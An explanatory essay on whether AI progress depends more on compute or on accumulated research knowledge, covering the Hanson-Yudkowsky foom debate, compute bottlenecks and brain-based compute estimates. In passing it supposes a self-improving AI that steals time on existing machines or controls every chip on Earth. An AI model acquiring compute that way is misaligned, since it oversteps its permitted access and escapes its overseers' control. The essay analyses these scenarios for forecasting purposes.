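# Whether AI progress needs large compute or can come from accumulated research knowledge and code

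## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing hardware and on knowledge of how to use it. Developers need hardware to train AI models and to test ideas for better ones. The knowledge is the field's accumulated research, built up over several decades in papers, code, trained models and the practical know-how of researchers. Hardware and knowledge have grown together, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed to progress.

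Suppose a company has an AI that is as good at AI research as the best humans. The AI has read the literature and has access to the company's source code, and the company can run many copies of it at once. Can these copies soon surpass everything the field has learned so far? If they can't, is it because they lack good ideas or because they have too few machines to test them on?

If research ideas limit AI progress more than computing power does, AI that matches the best researchers could lead to far stronger AI within months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this could happen even with a fixed amount of computing power. If computing power is the main limit, the pace of progress depends on how fast the world can build chip factories, data centres and power stations.

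### Compute for training, for running copies and for experiments

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses or, more loosely, the hardware that performs them. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. Hardware is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. At full speed, these would supply about 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

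The claim that advanced AI "needs a lot of compute" may refer to any of three kinds of compute. Training compute is used to train one model. The company in the example above has already used it to train its AI researcher, and will use more to train each successor. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, including running copies of it as researchers. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, apart from the final training run. In a typical test, researchers train one small model with a proposed change and another without it, compare the two, then repeat this at larger sizes to see whether the gain persists.

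An example with invented round numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose training takes 10^27 FLOP over 100 days, and one copy of the AI, working at the speed of a person, uses 10^15 FLOP per second. The training run then needs hardware that delivers a little over 10^20 FLOP per second. Once the run ends, the company can use the same hardware to run more than 100,000 copies as researchers, but that would leave no chips for their experiments. If the company splits the hardware evenly, it has about 58,000 researchers, each with the equivalent of one H100 for experiments. By pooling their share, they could repeat the original training run once in 200 days, or test five ideas a day using a thousandth of its compute for each. In this example, the dispute is over whether five small trials a day are enough for 58,000 excellent researchers.

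Experiments already take a large share of real budgets. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for generating artificial training data, experiments on how methods behave at larger sizes, basic research and other development work, so not all of it was experimental compute in the strict sense. The estimate covers only one company in one year, but it suggests that accumulated research can replace some compute, because a competitor who learns from the leaders what works can skip much of the exploration.

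The categories overlap in practice. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system in which AI companies would log and disclose their use of chips. Its category of internal inference includes a company's own coding agents, its evaluations of models, and "rollouts". Rollouts are the many attempts at a task that a model produces while developers train it by trial and error, so they are a form of inference done for the purpose of training.

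### From research labour to effective compute

Research labour is the thinking, coding and judging that people or AI systems do in research. Research labour and experimental compute together produce algorithmic progress, meaning improved methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If a new algorithm needs a third of the compute the old one did, and the developer runs it on twice the hardware, effective compute rises by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6. The result is about what the old algorithm would have achieved with six times the hardware. Without new hardware, the gain is still threefold, and a further threefold improvement in the algorithm would make it ninefold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same arithmetic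 for the overall capability of AI, multiplying training compute by the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover.

An algorithm may save two thirds of the compute on one task, or at one model size, and much less elsewhere, so these multipliers strictly hold only for the tasks and model sizes where someone has measured them.

Algorithmic progress also feeds back into research. A method that reduces the compute needed for training also reduces the compute needed for many experiments, and a more efficient model lets a company run more copies on the same chips. This feedback is separate from the elasticity of substitution, the economists' term for how far additional research labour can make up for missing experimental compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to company data and got divergent estimates of this elasticity.

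### Two views of a world without new chips

The disagreement is easier to see if we suppose that the world's supply of AI chips stopped growing tomorrow, while every existing chip kept running. Of the feedback loops described in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, only the software feedback loop, in which AI develops better AI software, could continue. The loops that run through better chip designs and greater chip production would stop.

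The halt would be abrupt. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Leading companies could still take chips from other users, since the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the chips in operation, so taking over all the rest would multiply their compute only five to seven times. At fourfold annual growth, their compute would grow that much in less than a year and a half.

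On the compute-centred view, progress depends mainly on how much compute is available for training and experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the case as an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate of rapid software progress. The sceptic points out that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to learn which methods work, and experiments take compute. Clever researchers can waste less compute, but only up to a point. The advocate replies that progress could then continue at the fast pace reached once compute use is fully optimised. The sceptic disagrees, because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ideas take more experiments, so with a fixed stock of chips, each year would bring less progress than the one before.

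So people who hold this view expect a burst of improvement after the freeze, while researchers cut waste, and then a slowdown that even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not prevent. They can point to the need to test whether a method still works at large scale, since Epoch AI lists the ability to run such tests as an advantage of laboratories with plenty of compute. They can also point to investment in data centres. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of it, and describes this as a bet that computing power will remain important. The spending is ambiguous evidence, though, because the same data centres also serve paying customers.

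On the knowledge-centred view, progress depends mainly on ideas and accumulated know-how, and a good enough researcher needs little extra compute. People who hold this view expect the freeze to matter much less. They think progress would continue, and might even speed up, because AI researchers would keep improving the software they run on. In the same note, Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. Compute matters only because researchers need it to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Abundant research labour could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and tune every part of the software. AI researchers may also become better, not just more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers that the note cites, the median guess was that progress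 would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they concern the quality of researchers, which a count of workers leaves out.

The sceptic can reply that the useful experiments may be those near the frontier, each using, say, 1% of a laboratory's compute, and that no gain in efficiency increases the number of those. Forethought answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is evidence that the number of such experiments does not strictly limit progress. It doesn't rule out a weaker effect, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and may have made up for some of the loss.

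Training time is also a constraint. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists it as an obstacle alongside the limit on experiments, since each new generation of AI could take months to train. Efficiency gains can shorten a training run, but a developer who uses them for that cannot also use the same gains to train a more capable model.

Few people in the debate hold either view in its pure form. Forethought is on the optimistic side about software. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute constant and still finds that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times faster than today and might be more than 10 times faster. It rules out 30 times faster unless a major new paradigm arrives, and it warns against trusting the exact numbers. The note on compute bottlenecks gives a 10% to 40%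 chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The threshold is a gain of five orders of magnitude in effective compute in under a year, equivalent to ten or eleven successive threefold improvements. The note considers a compute bottleneck unlikely to block the early stages but quite possible later on.

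Sceptics also make concessions. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology. Epoch AI calls the growth of compute the key physical trend behind frontier AI, but adds that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of it. The two sides still disagree about how far software alone could advance AI and how soon that progress would slow.

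### A question that has become partly empirical

AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing 80% of the company's code by June 2026, and that human review of that code had become the slow step. Campbell's September report, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), gives the company's figure for research and development as a whole. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR, an organisation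 that evaluates AI systems, has made a first outside measurement of the effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there was about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Cotra reports.

None of this amounts to the frozen-chip experiment, because the same companies keep adding hardware. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, traces the disagreements among experts to their underlying assumptions and asks what new evidence could test them. The evidence so far is of several kinds:

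- Arguments from first principles, many of them older than today's models, can show what is possible and which assumptions a forecast of rapid progress needs. They give no rates.
- Estimates from the brain and from evolution offer an outside figure for how much computation intelligence requires, and so for how far present algorithms might be from the best ones.
- A count of past research effort can show how much thinking AI copies would have to do to repeat the field's work, and how much they save by reading it.
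- Economic models turn the two views into equations. They show which values lead to acceleration and which to a stall, but the values have to come from data.
- Company records of staff, spending and chips can supply such values, for a handful of firms over a few years. More may follow: Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's allocation of compute among three measures it has begun to publish.
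- Experiments that run old and new algorithms at several scales can separate gains in method from gains in hardware, and can test whether cheap, small trials reveal what works at full size.
- Experiments that give AI systems human knowledge, or withhold it, come closest to measuring what that knowledge is worth in compute.
- Laboratories with skilled researchers and few chips are a natural test of the knowledge-centred view. Their results are hard to read, since they can also learn from richer rivals.
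- Observation inside the leading laboratories can show whether AI research labour has sped up progress, provided the observer can separate its effect from that of the growing stock of chips.

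## Early arguments over insight, accumulated knowledge and hardware

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, within weeks or even hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" was their word for such a burst of progress. No AI of the time could do research, so they argued from human evolution, economic history and a few programs that had stalled. Yudkowsky attributed progress mainly to a few great ideas, while Hanson emphasized many small ones and the hardware to use them.

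### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and scientific methods for thousands of years while the circuitry of the brain has stayed much the same, but that an AI could change its equivalent of that circuitry. For example, programmers might give an AI the ordinary programming problem of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories than the one it currently uses. If it found one, it could put the new method into its own source code and tackle the next problem with an improved memory.

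He concluded that past growth rates are a poor guide because no past process contained this loop. Hanson replied that growth had made new kinds of growth possible before, as with farming and industry, and that any new thing looks unprecedented or familiar depending on which features one considers.

Yudkowsky also held that such a loop should either stall or accelerate rapidly. A compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, can optimise itself once and run perhaps 50% faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Steady growth would require returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. The world economy is a possible counterexample, since it reinvests its output and has grown roughly exponentially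 for decades.

Yudkowsky expected insight to drive the loop. He defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems, as calculus did for physics. Hanson accepted the definition but expected insights to follow something like a power law, with many that help a little and very few that help a lot. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. He had the key ideas years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. The example doesn't fully answer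 Yudkowsky's argument, because Engelbart's tools could not change his brain.

By 2011 the dispute had narrowed to how large the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting large ones and replies to each.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others | Mating patterns, brain chemistry or tasks that support one another could explain this without any difference in architecture |
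| Human reasoning has many known failings | Every mind trades accuracy against speed and cost, and cheaper computing will buy more accuracy |
| Humans came to dominate chimpanzees | Humans accumulated insights through language and culture, which pay off only above a threshold |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Nor can people of low IQ, and nobody has shown that their brains lack some special architecture |
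| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, and brains did not change |
| Researchers who aim at general AI study architectures and share little content | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

The comparison with chimpanzees matters most for judging the value of accumulated knowledge. If Hanson is right that humans owe their position mainly to accumulated culture, an AI that could absorb that culture would need no great new idea. But chimpanzees raised among people do not pick up human culture, so something about the human brain must make it possible to learn. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2008, when he argued that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

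Hanson cited studies of innovation, which find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers had also told him that new architectures were usually rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes Hanson's recollection that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. That is evidence about the systems of the 1980s and early 1990s, none of which came close to general ability.

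### What "architecture" and "content" meant

In the debate, "architecture" meant the basic algorithms by which a mind learns, remembers and reasons, and how they fit together. "Content" meant what the mind has learned using those algorithms, including facts, skills and methods.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired Eurisko but drew opposite lessons from it, and Lenat's next project, Cyc, became their test case. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. His team set out to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, as logical statements, until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson admired the result and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky thought it was worthless. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a random string and seeing what the system could still do. He argued that a chess program would play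 as well as before, but Cyc would retain little beyond some simple mathematics. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson answered that a person whose every word came out as a random string could not hold a conversation either.

The distinction between content and architecture does not always hold. A modern neural network consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the program adjusts during training. The weights hold both the facts the network has learned and its procedures for arithmetic, translation or planning. Such a procedure is content in that it was learned, but it functions as architecture. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that the line between knowing facts and knowing procedures could blur in an AI.

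Yudkowsky expected the real burst of progress once an AI could do AI theory. His test for this was whether the AI could rewrite the field's standard textbook, but an AI that can do that has probably read the textbook. The field's accumulated research is also a kind of content, in this case about architecture, so an AI can gain new architectures by reading as well as by thinking.

Finally, a simple design may be very hard to find. Even if a mind could run on a few principles, as Yudkowsky supposed, its builders might have to try thousands of variations to find them, as Hanson supposed. Those trials use experimental compute, which an argument about the size of insights leaves out.

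### Hall's community of researchers

In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007), who worked on nanotechnology and AI, had already argued that self-improvement takes more than one mind. He noted that every program built to improve itself had eventually stopped improving, and that individual people do not improve without limit either. The scientific community apparently does, because it outlives its members and can search among many assumptions when one person would get stuck with a wrong one. Hall concluded that an AI could improve without limit if it reached the level of a research scientist and belonged to a community of such AIs. He also expected theories of the mind to take years to turn into software, with early versions full of bugs, so progress would be slower than an overnight takeoff.

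Hall also argued, in Tomasik's retelling, that an AI trying to become a superpower by improving itself would have to outpace a world economy of seven billion people, with all its natural resources and capital. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what others make more cheaply. Hall also complained that stories of an overnight takeoff are often circular, because they seem to assume "hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point" (quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement*, 2015).

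However, an AI can build on the rest of the world's work instead of repeating it. It can read what others publish, and a company can give it chips that others made. To speed up AI software, it has to outdo only the people who work on AI software, who are a tiny part of the economy. Salamon (2011), a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, pointed out that software can be copied, so Hall's community could be assembled quickly once one member exists. Hall's economic argument still applies to hardware, because advanced chips depend on suppliers all over the world, and no AI could soon do all of their work alone.

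### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the dispute as a question about returns. If an AI spends some thinking on improving itself, how much more thinking does the improvement give it to spend? He borrowed a symbol from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron in a reactor leads. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. He described three cases:

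- **Fizzle (k below 1).** In many problems, each equal step of improvement takes several times more computing than the one before. An AI that invests an amount of thinking w then gets back only about log(w). If w is a million, the return is about 14, and adding that to the next investment raises the next return by one part in a million. Millions of copies of a genius would achieve little more than one.
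- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it grows at a fairly steady rate. AI adds to the workforce, and growth speeds up by degrees. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*. So better minds did not become exponentially harder to find, at least up to the human level. People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could.

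The evidence from evolution is limited because it concerns a single lineage and a process that works very differently from engineering. Yudkowsky called his summary of it incredibly oversimplified. He offered no value for k and proposed that researchers write down explicit return curves and test them against history.

The speed of the loop also depends on how long each round takes. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's explosive case resembles this faster reaction, because the AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on existing machines,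 and need not wait for new chip factories. If these quick improvements fall short of k = 1 by themselves, progress has to wait for the factories. Whether they would fall short is the question behind the thought experiment of a world without new chips.

### A library waiting to be read

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI that became capable before it had absorbed what people know. Once it learned to read well, it could take in centuries of science very quickly. Content overhang is this large store of ready-made knowledge that an AI can use as soon as it can understand it. A single machine could then gain the content Hanson described without the slow community that produced it.

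Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that larger stocks of data improve AI, but sees no reason why reading even the whole Library of Congress should suddenly produce superintelligence. Humanity already has that library, and the knowledge "has only taken us so far". Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 that a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field, and who talk to one another, are not the same as one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly. Thorstad partly agrees. He writes that research slows down partly because a large stock of knowledge is hard to maintain, and that AI is good at maintaining one. Reading everything could therefore bring a real, but perhaps one-time, gain in research.

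Content overhang also depends on the AI becoming capable before it does its reading, and on that reading taking little compute.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad's main target is the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that AI may reach human level, and argues that nobody has properly supported the rates of growth that the rest of the story needs. A claim this strong requires strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

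- Good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and one tenth cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the stubborn tenth could be the wait for experiments.
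- Energy, capital and the laws of physics limit any path that relies on better hardware.
- Ability grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in compute has brought roughly linear gains.

Thorstad then turns to Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of making progress. For this to produce an intelligence explosion, Bostrom supposed that difficulty falls as AI improves, and he cited decades in which computer capacity kept doubling under what he described as roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. He adds that transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

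The record of chipmaking is solid evidence that research gets harder, though it concerns hardware, and software may behave differently. The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. Thorstad also allows that diminishing returns may not stop research that goes "a hop, skip or jump" beyond what is known, so his case is strongest against unlimited growth. A software intelligence explosion, which Forethought defines as a gain of five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year, is a smaller claim. If ability grows as slowly with compute as Thorstad thinks, that gain could happen without making AI anywhere near five orders of magnitude more intelligent.

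### Spare hardware when the first AI arrives

In the same debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996, though he said he had no real numbers behind this. Estimates based on the brain usually put the requirement far higher. If he was right, the world already had far more hardware than the first advanced AI would need, a situation called hardware overhang.

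Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with a popular forecast that cheap hardware would match the brain within a few decades and the software would follow within another two, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The forecast's weak point is the step from hardware to software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reports his and Shulman's evidence on that step. Better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

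They then considered two possibilities. If hardware is the limit, researchers know how to build the AI before any machine can run it. The first AI appears once the largest available machine can run a single copy. That leaves no spare capacity, so progress is only as fast as hardware improvement. If insight is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing ideas, so once they find them, they can run many copies at once, or very fast ones.

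Suppose a given sum buys twice as much computing every two years. In the hardware-limited case, a project starts with one copy of the AI and can afford two after two years. If the insight comes twenty years after the hardware is good enough, then after ten doublings the same sum pays for 1,024 copies on the first day. So optimists about software should expect AI to come early and take off gradually, while pessimists should expect it to come late and take off sharply. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an AI that comes late and takes off smoothly.

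The arithmetic is sound, but the argument for a sharp takeoff is in tension with one of its own premises. Sandberg attributed slow software progress to serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen in sequence. In his example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. If that is true of people, it should also be true of copies of an AI. Running the copies faster shortens the thinking steps, but not the wait for experimental results unless the experiments also get faster.

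The argument also covers only the hardware needed to run an AI. A developer with barely enough chips to train a model can run a great many copies of it on them afterwards, as the invented example in the previous section showed. The hardware-limited path therefore also leaves enough hardware for many copies. But the developer also wants these chips for experiments and for training the next model, so they are not idle as the chips Shulman and Sandberg imagined were.

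### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known historical argument for the compute-centred view. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation win in the end by a large margin. He argued that researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, simpler methods that can use more of it overtake the methods built on that knowledge.

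Sutton recalls that many computer chess researchers had spent years on programs that drew on human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. The researchers were dismayed, and some said brute force had won only this time. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen summarizes the two general methods that keep winning as search and learning.

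Sutton criticizes building human knowledge about domains such as chess or language into programs. His lesson does not count against better learning algorithms, which are also human knowledge, and the winning methods he describes came from research. His explanation also depends on compute continuing to get cheaper. He says researchers wrongly assume that the compute available to them is fixed, which would make using human knowledge one of the only ways to improve. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that assumption would be correct. His history is good evidence that growing compute has driven progress, but it does not show how far software could improve without that growth.

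### How the arguments fared

Large language models are a later test of much of this. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a large share of all public text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nearly all of these networks use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The transformer's core code is far shorter than Cyc's knowledge base, and the design works for images and sound as well as text.

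Hanson was right that content matters a great deal. The abilities of language models depend heavily on what people wrote, and developers put much effort into choosing and cleaning the text. The best-known exception is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go without human games, but the rules of those games supply all the information needed. Hanson was wrong about how to get content into a machine. Lenat meant to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand until it could read, whereas language models learned to read by training on text, and AI developers had no use for Cyc. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread between systems, as on the whole they have, while Yudkowsky expected incompatible architectures to keep improvements local.

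Yudkowsky was right that general ability would not need a separate module for every skill. In 2008 he doubted that anyone could build an AI to replace a person in a demanding job such as biological research without building something that could learn many other jobs too. Today's models fit that description. Hall had predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming became one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI does on a large scale.

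Yudkowsky's guess about compute looks poor so far. A desktop processor of 2008 could perform at most about 10^11 operations per second, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take it more than 300 million years. He can still argue that a far better designer would need far less, and nothing yet rules that out. But existing designers needed enormous amounts, and much of what they did fits Hanson's remark about applying old methods more vigorously.

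Yudkowsky also said his analysis ruled out a scenario in which programmers push an AI to human level, then to the level of a very clever person and somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly. Something like this has been happening. The doubling of pace that METR measured at Anthropic is a marked acceleration, but it is not foom. This doesn't yet settle whether Yudkowsky was wrong, because people still set research priorities and the supply of chips has grown throughout.

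AI models became capable by reading the public record over several generations, using large amounts of compute, whereas in Bostrom's content overhang an AI would become capable first and then read it. The gain therefore came gradually, and much of the public record is already used up. What remains is unpublished material, such as a laboratory's own code, its notes and the results of its failed experiments. In 2008 Yudkowsky briefly mentioned another kind of overhang, which is that people may not have drawn all the conclusions that their existing data support. If so, AI researchers could make progress using experiments that have already been run.

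## Estimates of the compute needed, based on the brain and evolution

Yudkowsky guessed, without numbers to support it, that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer. Biology provides a basis for a numerical estimate, since the human brain is a general intelligence that learns its skills in a few decades. Expressing the brain's activity in FLOP gives an estimate of what an AI might need, without relying on the AI methods of the day.

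In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled that up to 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008 without producing human-level AI, as Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec had counted only the compute needed to run a brain, and later estimates added the compute needed to train one.

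### One brain, one upbringing

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on AI and graphics chips, made a simple version of this estimate. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, multiplied the brain's speed by the length of an upbringing and then converted the result for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training:

1. Signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between its neurons, about 10^14 times per second. He counts each crossing as one operation.
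2. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and learn a profession. That makes 10^23 operations.
3. Most synapses are silent at any moment, and the brain does no work for them. A GPU multiplies whole blocks of numbers, zeros included, so it might need 10^16 FLOP per second to keep up. The total becomes 10^25.
4. A synapse stores a value and computes with it in the same place. A GPU has to fetch its numbers from memory, and it can multiply about a thousand times faster than it can fetch. Cannell allows for this by putting the range at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

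The first two steps use rough measurements. The last two depend on how well the software suits the chip, so the width of the range depends partly on a judgement about programming.

Cannell also argued that nobody should expect to build a computer vastly more energy-efficient than the brain. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the physical minimum energy. Cannell replied that the brain performs 10^14 operations per second on about 10 watts. Cutting that power a millionfold would leave roughly one electronvolt per operation, which is less than any ordinary computer needs to perform such an operation reliably. Exotic "reversible" computers might manage it, but they would probably be huge or fragile.

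Even if this is right, it concerns the energy used per operation, and a better algorithm saves energy by needing fewer operations. Readers of Cannell's earlier post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, also objected that a company can build a factory-sized machine and pay for the electricity, so the brain's energy efficiency does not limit how capable an AI can become. Cannell accepted that energy would not tightly constrain the first human-level AIs.

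### Retraining on every chip in the world

Cannell used his total to set an upper bound on the speed of self-improvement. He argued that an AI that designs a better learning algorithm must then train a new model with it, and he assumed that each level above human takes ten times the compute of the previous one. He estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, each delivering 10^15 FLOP per second.

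That stock has since grown at least twentyfold. The table repeats the calculation with the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025.

| | Cannell's stock, 2023 | Stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million | 20 million |
| FLOP per day at full speed | about 10^26 | about 1.7 × 10^27 |
| Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | 28 hours | 83 minutes |
| Levels above human in a week, if human level takes 10^26 FLOP | 0.6 | 2 |
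| Levels above human in a week, if human level takes 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 | 4 |

The present stock is even larger, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. So Cannell's bound, a serious obstacle to an overnight takeoff in 2023, is now a much weaker one.

This estimate still assumes that one AI controls every chip on Earth and can train across all of them without losing efficiency. Cannell thought both unlikely, and estimated that without efficient long-distance training each cycle would take 10 to 100 times longer. A more realistic figure comes from a single site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. If GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP, as Cannell supposed,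 that site would need about two weeks for 10^26 FLOP and more than four months for 10^27. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than halve those times. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in November 2026.

A reader called Mishka objected that not every improvement would need a full retraining, because AI researchers would mostly adjust and combine existing models, and would rarely do large training runs. Cannell agreed with much of this, but answered that large training runs were the only way current models gained lasting new knowledge. Developers have used extra chips to train bigger models, and their runs have become longer. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach about nine months, the most that makes economic sense, around 2027. The retraining calculation also leaves out the experiments needed to find the better algorithm, so even a correct retraining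 time is only the minimum length of a cycle.

### From one childhood to all of evolution

Natural selection has already shaped a newborn's brain, and an AI developer may need compute to reproduce some of that shaping. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI means AI with an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra tried to cover the whole range of possibilities by making several estimates, which she called anchors, and weighting each by how plausible she found it. The central values below follow Epoch AI's summary of her work.

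| Anchor | Assumption | FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what one brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards for cruder methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | The model runs at about the brain's speed and needs as much data as the trend in existing networks implies | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
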